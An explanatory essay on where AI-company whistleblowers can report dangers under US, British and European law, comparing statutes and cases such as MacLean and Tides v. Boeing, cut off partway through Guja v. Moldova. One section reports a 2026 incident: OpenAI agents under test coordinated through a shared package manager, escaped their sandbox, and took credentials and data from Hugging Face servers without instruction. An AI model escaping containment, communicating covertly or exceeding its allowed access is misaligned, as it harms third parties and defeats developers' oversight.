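# Where AI whistleblowers can report when no regulator covers frontier AI safety

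## What whistleblower law protects, and why the recipient matters

Whistleblower law forbids employers from punishing workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger. Such punishment, called retaliation, can include dismissal, demotion, lost pay or blacklisting. The United States has no general law of this kind. Congress and the states have passed many separate statutes, each for its own industry or type of misconduct, and many of them protect a report only if it goes to a listed recipient, such as a manager, a government agency or a legislator. An airline mechanic can easily meet that condition by reporting to the aviation regulator. The condition is harder to meet for people who build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which come from a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because no American agency has the general job of overseeing the safety of those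 models.

### Dismissal at will

*Filling in the Gap* (Ali, 2026) explains that employment is "at will" in every state except Montana, meaning that an employer may dismiss a worker at any time and for no reason unless a contract provides otherwise. Statutes make exceptions for race, age, disability and, in some places, whistleblowing. A worker who loses her job after warning of a danger therefore has a claim only if an exception covers her.

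Often no law prohibits what a worker reports. Catherine Coward, a psychiatric nurse in Georgia, told her supervisor that severe understaffing had made a patient's suicide attempt possible, and the hospital fired her. Her claim under the state's whistleblower statute failed because no Georgia law made understaffing illegal. Ali notes that most state statutes likewise require the worker to report something unlawful, or something she reasonably believes is unlawful.

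Judges have created their own exception to at-will employment, which lets workers sue over a dismissal that violates "public policy". Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, count forty-four states that have this exception, but courts tend to read it narrowly. Ali describes the case of Todd Jarrell, a cable technician in West Virginia who reported that coworkers were sabotaging communication lines to earn overtime for repairing them. The sabotage was a crime, and Jarrell alleged that someone had died because the lines were down during a medical emergency. He lost because the court read the criminal statute as protecting property and concluded that it therefore expressed no substantial public policy. If a worker can lose after reporting a crime that allegedly led to a death, one who reports a lawful danger seems unlikely to win.

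### Four questions

Statutes give more certainty than judges do, and the Congressional Research Service's *Survey of Federal Whistleblower and Anti-Retaliation Laws* reviewed forty at the federal level alone. Whether a statute protects a particular disclosure depends on who made the report, what it was about, who received it, and how it was made.

The broadest federal whistleblower law, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, excludes most AI workers. It covers reports of danger as well as illegality, but only when a government employee makes them. Tech workers have no dedicated federal statute, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds. They have to rely on workplace safety or securities fraud laws when those apply to their case.

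On "what", the states differ sharply. California matters most because most frontier developers have their headquarters there. Its general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects reports of a violation of law or regulation. New York's statute goes further and also protects a worker who reasonably believes that her employer's practice poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The difference is easy to see in an example from LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide by a legal research institute. Safety tests show that a model, with a little coaxing, gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway, and a tester tells the government. Unless the release broke some rule, section 1102.5 does nothing for her. (California has since added a separate law for frontier AI, SB 53,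 which covers some dangers of catastrophic size.)

A worker can lose legal protection by reporting to the wrong recipient. California and New York both cover reports made inside the company or to government. According to the Ombuds office, some federal laws cover only reports to Congress or an inspector general, while others also cover public disclosures. Ali points out that a worker who files in the wrong place can lawfully be fired for a report that would otherwise have been protected, and that many whistleblowers have no lawyer to warn them.

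The last question, "in what manner", covers order and secrecy. Many state statutes require the worker to go to a supervisor first, while others require her to go to the government first. On secrecy, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a worker who discloses a trade secret to an official or a lawyer, but only if she does so in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act therefore does not protect a worker who gives an agency confidential details of a danger that is legal, even if she has told nobody else.

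### Three levels of recipient

Wilson and colleagues sort recipients into three levels: the employer, a government body, and the public, which mostly means the press. American lawmakers have generally favoured reports to the employer and the government. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law against corporate fraud, protects reports to supervisors, federal agencies and members of Congress, but does not list newspapers as recipients.

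The recipient matters partly because disclosures can reveal confidential information. LawAI observes that a law protecting every disclosure about a frontier model would let a company obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring one of the rival's employees. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help other people reproduce it. Wilson and colleagues think companies exaggerate the conflict with trade secrets, since a worker can usually report that a model is dangerous without revealing how the company trained it. That seems right for many warnings, but less so for warnings about weak security, which consist mostly of describing the vulnerability.

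Recipients also differ in their ability to check a claim and act on it. A manager can read the logs and stop a test the same afternoon, and an agency with the right powers can demand documents and give orders. A journalist can do none of this. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) covers companies' reports to government, which it says should reach decision-makers who can "assess, verify, and act on" the information. The same standard fits workers' warnings.

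All of this assumes that the recipient will handle a report properly, and the case for going public begins where that assumption fails. The company may be the problem. In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". A government body may lack power. Arnold and Llerena warn that a report which sits in a state agency with limited authority brings most of the drawbacks of reporting and little of the benefit. A government body may also lack independence. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, had been asked to report informally to a White House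 office. A worker whose warning embarrassed a company close to the White House would have reason to hesitate before going to CAISI, though the request does not show that anyone there would bury a warning.

Press coverage has sometimes worked when the law did not. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the law as having offered him "scant protection". His case suited publicity because anyone can read and judge a contract clause, whereas very few newspaper readers can judge whether a test environment is secure.

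### Two addresses

A worker who wants to use one of these statutes may need two offices, which people often confuse. One receives her warning and deals with the danger, and the other hears her complaint if her employer punishes her for giving the warning.

In aviation, separate agencies handle safety problems and retaliation. Under a federal law known as AIR21, a worker may raise an air safety concern with her employer or the federal government, and the Federal Aviation Administration investigates the safety problem. If her employer retaliates, she has 90 days to complain to the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA has handled these complaints slowly. It took nearly four years to investigate one by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, according to Wilson and colleagues. They conclude that AI workers should be able to move a case to federal court if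 the Labor Department has not decided it within 180 days.

Many other federal statutes send retaliation complaints to OSHA or to a court. According to the Ombuds office, deadlines range from 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act to three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act. A worker who wins may get money or her job back, but the process doesn't fix the problem she reported. The Labor Department can decide why a company fired someone without understanding neural networks. A statute can therefore give AI workers an excellent place to complain about retaliation and still leave them with no competent office to receive the warning itself.

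### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Exactly this kind of danger occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, taking many steps on their own inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The sandboxes had no direct internet access for this test, but they got software through a package manager called Artifactory, which had a limited connection to the outside.

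According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents working on separate tasks left one another messages inside Artifactory, exploited previously unknown flaws to reach the internet, and searched for solutions to the test. On 10 July one of them found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next few days the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data, though no human had told them to. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part.

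Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system whose underlying model the company could not identify, and said that the company had informed law enforcement. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, its staff linked it to the intrusion the next day, and OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

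For whistleblower law, the weeks before the break-in matter most. An agent first got unintended internet access on 26 May, and in late May an internal team at OpenAI saw both disallowed internet access and agents using the improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. When an outage forced a security response in early July, the leaders in charge of it did not know about the message board. They had Artifactory rebuilt and resumed the tests. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone suffered for speaking up, but people inside the company had seen part of the problem about six weeks before the agents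 reached Hugging Face, and that information did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

### An engineer who sees it coming

Suppose one of those people had understood what she was seeing. Sayidali and colleagues consider a similar case, in which an employee foresees the escape, believes it to be a substantial and specific danger to the public, and tells a government body. They find it unclear whether current law would protect her.

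Her main difficulty is that no statute obliges a developer to keep a model under test inside its sandbox. In August 2026, OpenAI asked for California's law to require monitoring and stronger cybersecurity during model development (Fortune, 2026), which suggests that the law did not already require them. She might argue that an escape would end in computer crime, but *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to a company whose AI agent broke in by itself. Her protection would then depend on an unsettled legal question about a crime that had not yet happened.

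She also could not easily say that her employer was hiding something it had a duty to report. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that California did not require OpenAI to report even the actual break-in. Arnold and Llerena are more cautious, and probably closer to the truth. California, New York and Illinois list the same four kinds of reportable incident, three of which require actual harm such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The break-in might meet all of those conditions, but the last looks hard to satisfy.

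The engineer could take her warning to any of five people:

- Her manager could stop the test, and may also be the person who approved it.
- A state attorney general could investigate, but may need a suspected breach of state law to start from. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the incident in August, more than a month after the break-in.
- An official at CAISI would probably understand the problem fastest. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that carries the body's new official name.
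- A member of Congress could ask questions in public and propose a law, and has no power to halt a test.
- A reporter could make the danger known to everyone, including people who would like to exploit it.

### What "missing regulator" means

Several agencies have some role in overseeing AI companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission can act if a company misleads investors about safety, law enforcement can investigate a break-in, and California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents. But none of these agencies has general jurisdiction over the safety of frontier models, meaning the legal power to investigate whether a model is dangerous and order changes before anyone has misled investors or broken into a computer.

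Two bills from the week of OpenAI's disclosure address gaps that members of Congress saw in AI oversight. One would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). The other, the FRONTIER Act, would create national rules on risk management, independent audits and incident reporting for the largest developers (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). When the first agent escaped its sandbox in May 2026, the engineer could have found several agencies willing to read her letter, but none could have ordered OpenAI to stop the test merely because it was unsafe.

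## How American law came to list the permitted recipients, 1978–2018

Congress has given federal employees broader protection than other workers. A federal civil servant can usually report a serious danger to anyone, including a newspaper, and still be protected. Workers at private companies are usually protected only if they report to a recipient listed in the statute that covers them.

### What federal employees may report, and to whom

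In 1778 the Continental Congress resolved that everyone in its service had a duty to report misconduct to "Congress or other proper authority", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024). For a long time, such declarations came with no means of enforcement. A 1912 law guaranteed federal employees the right to communicate with members of Congress. The modern system began with the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which protected federal whistleblowers, set up an Office of Special Counsel to investigate retaliation, and created a Merit Systems Protection Board to judge the cases.

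It did not work well at first. Surveys in 1980 and 1983 found that 70 percent of federal employees who knew of fraud, waste or abuse had not reported it. The share who kept quiet for fear of reprisal rose from 20 to 37 percent between the two surveys. Congress responded with the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which let employees take their own cases to the Board and made retaliation easier to prove.

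The Act covers violations of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if the danger breaks no rule. The Board considers how likely and how imminent the harm is when deciding whether the danger is specific, and how severe it would be when deciding whether the danger is substantial. An employee doesn't have to be right, so long as a disinterested observer with the same facts could reasonably reach the same conclusion. A policy disagreement alone is not enough. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that the phrase "substantial and specific danger" has three decades of case law behind it, which helps to explain why people drafting AI laws keep borrowing it.

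The Act protects "any disclosure", whoever receives it. The courts have applied it to a chief of the US Park Police who spoke to the *Washington Post*, but they have also tried to narrow it. In 2001 a federal appeals court decided that telling a wrongdoer about his own misconduct was not a "disclosure". Congress reversed that rule in 2012. This was sensible, because the manager who approved a risky decision is often the first person an employee would think of telling.

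Federal employees who disclose information to the public are not protected if a law "specifically" prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for national defence or foreign affairs. They may still report it to an inspector general or the Special Counsel. The Special Counsel has 45 days to decide whether the report is substantially likely to show wrongdoing or danger. If it is, the head of the agency under suspicion must investigate and report back, normally within 60 days, and the Special Counsel sends the result to the President and the relevant committees of Congress.

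### The air marshal who called a reporter

In *Dep't of Homeland Sec. v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court considered how far an agency could shrink this protection by writing its own secrecy rules. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed its air marshals, including Robert MacLean, on an al Qaeda plan to hijack airliners. A few days later it sent him a text message cancelling all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. MacLean thought this was dangerous, and also illegal because federal law required a marshal on every high-risk flight. His supervisor told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels. MacLean then called the inspector general's office, where an agent said nothing could be done, so he told a reporter at MSNBC. Members of Congress criticised the cancellations once the story was out, and within 24 hours the TSA had put the marshals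 back on the flights.

The TSA identified MacLean as the source only after colleagues recognised his voice in a television interview he had given in disguise. It fired him in April 2006 for revealing "sensitive security information", which its regulations kept confidential.

The Supreme Court ruled for him by seven votes to two, largely on the meaning of the word "law". The Act protects reports of a violation of any "law, rule, or regulation", but its exception covers only disclosures "specifically prohibited by law". Congress had used the longer phrase nine times in the same section, so Chief Justice Roberts read "law" alone as excluding regulations. Otherwise an agency could escape the Act by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing. The Court also found that the statute behind the TSA's rules did not itself prohibit the disclosure, because it told the agency to write rules and let it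 decide what to forbid.

The government argued that a ruling for MacLean would leave the secrecy of security information to the judgment of each of the TSA's 60,000 employees. Roberts accepted the concern as legitimate but said Congress or the President would have to address it. Nearly nine years after his dismissal, MacLean had established only that the exception did not apply to him, and he still had to show that his disclosure met the Act's other conditions.

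Under the Act, a civil servant at CAISI who found in testing that a model was dangerous could probably take the warning to a newspaper, unless a statute specifically forbade revealing the company's information. But the engineer who built the model could not use the Act at all. Even the civil servant might not be covered, since the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds notes that the Act excludes people in significant policy-making or advisory positions.

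### The First Amendment and private employers

Government employees can also appeal to the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech even when it acts as an employer. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court held that public employees keep some right to speak as citizens on public matters, including matters that concern their own offices. Courts must weigh that right against the employer's interest in running an efficient service. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court gave no such protection in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) to things employees say as part of their official duties, such as in a memo to a supervisor.

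The First Amendment restrains only the government, not private employers. An engineer could use it to challenge a state law that made it a crime for engineers to criticise AI companies, but not to challenge her company's decision to fire her for the same criticism. For that she needs the uncertain public-policy exception or a statute, which protects her only if she meets its terms. A statute's list of permitted recipients can therefore matter far more to a private worker than to MacLean.

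### Nuclear and airline workers

The Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law* counts at least 18 federal statutes that protect particular groups of private-sector workers. These protections work best in industries that already have a strong regulator.

In nuclear power, for example, the provision in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)* bars an employer from punishing a worker for telling the employer about an alleged violation of the nuclear laws, or for refusing to take part in a violation she has pointed out. It also protects a worker who testifies before Congress or starts or assists an enforcement proceeding. It applies to plant operators, licence applicants, many contractors, and even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants.

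A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, which must then notify the Commission. The Commission may not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because her complaint is pending. If she loses her complaint, the Commission may not treat that as evidence that the hazard doesn't exist. This rule makes sense because a company might prove that it would have dismissed her anyway, perhaps for lateness, and she could still be right about the reactor.

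Airline workers have a broader choice of recipients. AIR21, whose text appears in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, lists the employer and the "Federal Government", so a worker does not have to find the correct office. It also covers a report she is about to make. If she later complains of retaliation, the Labor Department must send her allegations and the substance of her evidence to the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so the agency learns of the safety problem even if she never wrote to it. The FAA can also fine a company that disobeys an order to reinstate a whistleblower.

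Both statutes protect reports of violations and do not mention lawful dangers. This probably matters little to nuclear and aviation workers, because regulators have written so many standards for reactors and aircraft that someone who sees a serious hazard can often name the rule it breaks. Frontier AI has no such regulator and few such standards. If Congress copied AIR21 and replaced "aviation" with "AI", an engineer would therefore have few violations to report.

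Congress has sometimes protected private workers who report hazards, not only those who report violations. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) cites the protection for railroad workers who report "hazardous safety or security conditions". So Congress chose to focus on violations in particular statutes, and it could choose differently for AI.

### Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

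The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is more useful to AI workers than the nuclear or aviation laws because it applies to public companies in any industry. Section 806, reproduced in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, covers companies that register securities or file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as well as the subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts. It therefore covers an AI developer inside a listed group, such as Google DeepMind.

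Section 806 covers only reports of mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, violations of SEC rules, and violations of federal law on fraud against shareholders. The worker needs only a reasonable belief that one of these has occurred. Three clauses set out whom she may tell.

Clause (A) covers "a Federal regulatory or law enforcement agency". The SEC and the FBI qualify, but a state attorney general does not, because the agency must be federal. CAISI is federal, but it neither regulates companies nor enforces criminal law, so reports to it also appear to fall outside the clause.

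Clause (B) covers "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress", so a whistleblower can report by writing to a single member, without waiting for an invitation to testify.

Clause (C) covers a supervisor, or another person working for the employer who has authority to "investigate, discover, or terminate misconduct". An internal auditor or compliance officer should qualify, but a colleague without such authority would not.

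A separate paragraph protects workers who file, testify in or assist with legal proceedings about the same kinds of fraud. Anyone who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. If the Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the worker may sue in federal court and have a jury trial. A worker who wins gets her job back, with lost pay, interest and legal costs. Her employer cannot make her sign these rights away or force the dispute into arbitration.

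These are strong remedies, but few people obtained them in the early years. According to Gitau and colleagues, Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who helped write the provision, complained that the Labor Department's narrow readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of the workers worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress added subsidiaries to the text in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) the Supreme Court confirmed that the section also protects employees of a public company's contractors. These changes let more people report but added no one to the list of recipients.

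### The Boeing auditors

Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides learned the consequences of going outside that list. In 2007 they audited the computer controls behind Boeing's financial reporting. Both complained to managers about pressure to rate the controls as effective, and about outside contractors auditing controls they had helped design. In late April a reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* left them messages. Neither replied at once, because they hoped to settle the matter inside the company.

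A month later the reporter came to Neumann's house, and he talked to her. Tides contacted her in July, after a poor performance review, and sent her emails and internal documents. The newspaper published its article on 17 July. Boeing monitored the two men's computers and email, interviewed them, and fired them that autumn for releasing company information without permission.

In court, the auditors argued that Section 806 protected disclosures to the media because it covers a worker who causes information "to be provided" to one of the listed recipients, and members of Congress and federal officials read newspapers. Judge Silverman (2011), in *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, rejected this argument for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California. He reasoned that almost anything a worker tells anyone might eventually reach Congress, so the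 list would have no purpose on the auditors' reading. Congress could have included the media, or protected "any disclosure" as it had for federal employees, but it did neither. He also cited a Senate report on the bill, which referred to federal officials "with the authority to remedy the wrongdoing".

The court did not decide whether the auditors' concerns amounted to fraud. It also did not decide whether contact with the press could ever fall under the separate paragraph on legal proceedings, because only an outside group had raised that point. But its main holding is clear and should worry anyone who plans to go public as a last resort. The auditors had complained internally for months, and clause (C) may well have protected those complaints, but that did not help them once Boeing fired them for talking to the reporter.

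Silverman thought Congress had meant to protect reports only to people with the capacity or authority to act on them. This reading of section 806 is hard to fault, but MacLean's experience fits badly with the idea that those are the people who act on warnings. Two official recipients did nothing about his warning, while a news story changed the policy in a day.

### "Tell the SEC"

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 narrowed the list to one recipient, the SEC. It offers rewards for information that leads the SEC to impose penalties, and it forbids retaliation against "whistleblowers", whom it defines as people who give the SEC information about securities violations.

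Paul Somers had not done that. SCOTUSblog's *Whistling while you work is whistling in the wind* describes how he told senior management at Digital Realty Trust, a real estate investment company, that his supervisor had removed internal controls required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. He lost his job, allegedly because of the report. Section 806 covers such internal reports, but he missed the 180-day deadline for filing a complaint with the Labor Department. Seven months after the alleged retaliation, he sued under Dodd-Frank instead.

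The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that an internal report was not enough. Most courts that had considered the question had thought it was, as had the SEC in its own rules. Somers did not meet Congress's definition of a "whistleblower" because he had not reported to the SEC. Justice Ginsburg wrote that courts could not drop the condition Congress had imposed, "tell the SEC", as quoted by Courthouse News.

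Somers and the federal government had argued that this would be strange, because the same retaliation would be lawful or unlawful under Dodd-Frank depending on whether the worker had also written to the SEC. They added that lawyers and auditors, who often have to report problems internally first, would be without Dodd-Frank protection in the meantime. The Court answered that Congress wanted to encourage reports to the SEC, and that lawyers and auditors could still gain protection by contacting the SEC before any retaliation occurred.

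That answer is coherent, but it penalises workers for doing what most companies ask of them. A worker who goes to her boss first and is fired that afternoon has no claim under Dodd-Frank. She can still bring a claim under section 806 if it covers her employer and she files in time. Several AI workers have since taken their concerns to the SEC, whose mission is to protect investors.

### California and New York

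State laws fill some of these gaps because they can apply to private employers in any industry. California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects an employee who gives information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the reported violation. It also protects her when she gives information or testimony to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

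The agency need not be federal or a regulator, so on the plain wording both the state attorney general and CAISI would count. A legislative committee holding a hearing is a public body conducting an inquiry, but a single member of Congress who receives a letter is not obviously an agency or an inquiry. The section does not list the press.

Its larger weakness is that the reported conduct must be illegal, which ruled out the tester's claim in the biological-weapon example. Bullock and Arnold add that American criminal law is broad enough that, after a disaster, a creative prosecutor could find a crime in a reckless release. An employee who quietly warned the right agency beforehand could not count on that. If the company had also misled investors by publicly misdescribing its test results, she might be able to report that as illegal, but she would not have this option if the company had said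 nothing about the results.

New York Labor Law section 740 had a similar problem before 2022, because a worker generally had to show an actual violation of law that also endangered the public. An amendment that took effect in January 2022 requires only a reasonable belief in a violation or in a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also extended the law to former employees and independent contractors.

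New York protects disclosure to a supervisor or a "public body", which it defines unusually broadly. The term covers Congress, state legislatures, and their individual members and employees, as well as courts, prosecutors, police, and federal, state or local agencies and executive departments. CAISI qualifies because it is part of the Commerce Department. New York does not list the press either. Before going to a public body, a worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer and give it a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She may skip this step in several situations, including when the danger is imminent and serious, or when she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows and will not act.

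### The engineer under each statute

The engineer who foresees an escape from the sandbox could warn her manager, a state attorney general, CAISI, a member of Congress or a reporter. In this example, the weak sandbox breaks no law.

| Law | Does it cover her? | Does it cover a lawful danger? | Which of the five may she tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | No, she is not a federal employee | Yes | All five, unless secrecy rules apply |
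| Nuclear statute | No | No | Her manager; Congress, if she testifies |
| Aviation statute (AIR21) | No | No | Her manager; CAISI and probably a member of Congress |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Only if her employer is a public company, or a covered subsidiary or contractor | No, mainly fraud | Her manager; a member of Congress |
| Dodd-Frank | Only once she has told the SEC | No, only securities violations | None of them, without a report to the SEC |
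| California, section 1102.5 | Yes, if she works there | No | Her manager, the attorney general and CAISI; a member of Congress is uncertain |
| New York, section 740 | Yes, if she works there | Yes, if substantial and specific | All except the reporter |

In California she can easily find a permitted recipient, but the subject of her report doesn't qualify. The federal employees' law would help with a prediction that the escape will lead to computer crime, because it covers potential violations that are "real and immediate". The Board reasoned that employees should not have to wait for the violation to happen. A California court might find that reasoning persuasive, though it would be interpreting a different statute. SB 53 might still cover her if the danger were catastrophic. Under section 806 she would have to present her warning about the sandbox as a claim of fraud, which might work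 if the company had assured investors that its tests were secure.

New York offers her the best chance, but she could still lose there. Before anything has escaped, her employer would call the danger speculative. After 26 May 2026, when an OpenAI agent first got unintended internet access, an engineer in her position could have cited that event to make the danger much more specific. She would have more trouble arguing that it threatened "public health or safety". The agents later stole credentials and some private data from another company, but a court might see that as harm to property, much as the West Virginia court saw the sabotage of communication lines. She would have a better argument if she explained what agents with the same abilities could do to a hospital or a power grid, but her warning would become less specific as she moved further from the test in front of her.

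She would also face the duty to tell her employer first. If she knew that on-call staff had let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, she could reasonably argue that her supervisors knew about the problem and would not correct it, and go straight to CAISI or a member of Congress. Section 740 would not protect her if she went straight to a reporter, however imminent the danger was.

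## When British and European law protects telling the press, 1998–2023

Unlike the American statutes open to the engineer, British and European law sometimes protect a worker who goes to the press. Both use a stepped model, in which the conditions for protection are loosest for telling an employer, usually somewhat stricter for telling an outside authority, and strictest for telling the press.

### Britain's three steps

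Parliament adopted this model in the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added rules on "protected disclosures" to the Employment Rights Act 1996. When Lord Borrie introduced the bill in the House of Lords, he promised that it would protect workers who raised a matter "in a responsible and reasonable way", as quoted in Brightmine's *The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*.

The worker must reasonably believe that her information tends to show one of several kinds of failure. These include crimes, breaches of legal obligations, and past, present or likely dangers to anyone's health or safety. A danger counts even if nobody has broken a law. The tester in the biological-weapon example would have a reportable danger in Britain. So would the engineer with the weak sandbox if she could connect an escape to somebody's health or safety, though a risk of stolen passwords might not be enough.

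The recipient then determines what else she needs. These are the present conditions:

| Recipient | What she must reasonably believe | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Her employer | The information tends to show a listed failure, and reporting it is in the public interest | None |
| A prescribed person | The same, and also that the information is substantially true and falls within that person's remit | None |
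| Anyone else, including the press | The same as for her employer, and also that the information is substantially true | She does not act for personal gain, telling this recipient is reasonable, and she meets one of three extra conditions |
| Anyone else, if the failure is exceptionally serious | The same as in the row above | She does not act for personal gain, and telling this recipient is reasonable |

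The 1998 Act also required workers to make all these disclosures in good faith. Parliament removed that condition in 2013. The notes to the *Employment Rights Act 1996* record the change for the rule on exceptionally serious failures.

### Prescribed persons

A prescribed person is an outside body or individual that the government has listed to receive whistleblowers' reports on stated subjects. Prescribed persons usually oversee their sector, often as its regulator, according to the government's *Whistleblowing prescribed persons guidance*. The list therefore tends to grow as regulators gain new duties. For example, *Amendments to the Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* extended the entry for Ofcom, the communications regulator, to cover its work under the Online Safety Act 2023. The government also added a section on cyber matters in March 2023 and several new recipients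 in June 2026, according to *Whistleblowing: list of prescribed people and bodies*.

If the government has listed nobody for a particular danger, the worker has no middle step. She could write to her member of Parliament, but that may not help much if there is no regulator to reach. A 2014 order, *2014 No. 596*, made members of the House of Commons prescribed persons only for matters already on the list. In Parallel Parliament's record of the *Draft Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) (Amendment) Regulations 2022 Debate* (2022), a minister explained that they have no regulatory function and are there to help constituents reach a regulator.

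An expert public body that is not on the list generally counts as "anyone else", as a newspaper does. An engineer who wrote to the AI Security Institute would qualify for the easier conditions of the middle step only if the list named the institute for the danger she was reporting. Otherwise she would have to meet the conditions for telling the press, although a tribunal would probably find it more reasonable to tell government testers than to tell a reporter.

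Her employer could remove this difficulty. Under the Act, a worker who reports to an outsider through a procedure her employer has authorised counts as having told her employer. An AI company could therefore name an outside recipient in its reporting policy without waiting for the government to update the list, and British staff who reported to that recipient would only have to meet the Act's easiest conditions for protection.

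### Telling a British newspaper

Unless the failure is exceptionally serious, a worker who goes to the press must meet at least one of these conditions:

- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she tells it or a prescribed person.
- Nobody is prescribed for the failure, and she reasonably believes that someone is likely to conceal or destroy the evidence if she tells her employer.
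- She has already given substantially the same information to her employer or a prescribed person.

Going to the press must also be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal must consider who received the information, how serious the failure is, whether it is continuing or likely to happen, and any duty of confidentiality the employer owes to others. If the worker relies on an earlier report, the tribunal also considers what its recipient did about it, or could reasonably have been expected to do. An engineer who told her manager on Monday and a newspaper on Tuesday would meet the third condition, but she might still lose because the manager had no time to act.

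The two Boeing auditors might have done better under these rules. If their internal complaints contained substantially the same information they gave the reporter, they would have met the third condition, and the dispute would then have been over whether it was reasonable to go to the newspaper.

A worker who reports an exceptionally serious failure does not have to meet any of the three conditions, so she can go straight to the press. The government's April 2026 guidance, *Whistleblowing*, notes that the law does not define "exceptionally serious" and that courts and tribunals decide case by case. A model that could help a novice kill thousands of people ought to qualify, and since the Act covers likely dangers, the worker should not have to wait for a death. The weak sandbox is a harder case. Even a worker who is right that a failure is exceptionally serious could lose if the tribunal thinks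 she chose an unreasonable recipient.

### Guja, Heinisch and Halet

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg reaches similar results by a less predictable method. It applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds Britain as well as the EU's member states. Article 10 protects freedom of expression. A worker cannot sue her employer in Strasbourg, but she can complain that her country's courts failed to protect this freedom when they upheld her dismissal.

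The Court set out its approach in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. In January 2003 he gave a newspaper two letters the office had received. One was from the deputy speaker of Parliament and appeared to pressure prosecutors over a case against four police officers. The other, from a deputy interior minister, showed that one of the officers had a previous conviction for offences including illegal detention. The newspaper published both, and the office dismissed Guja.

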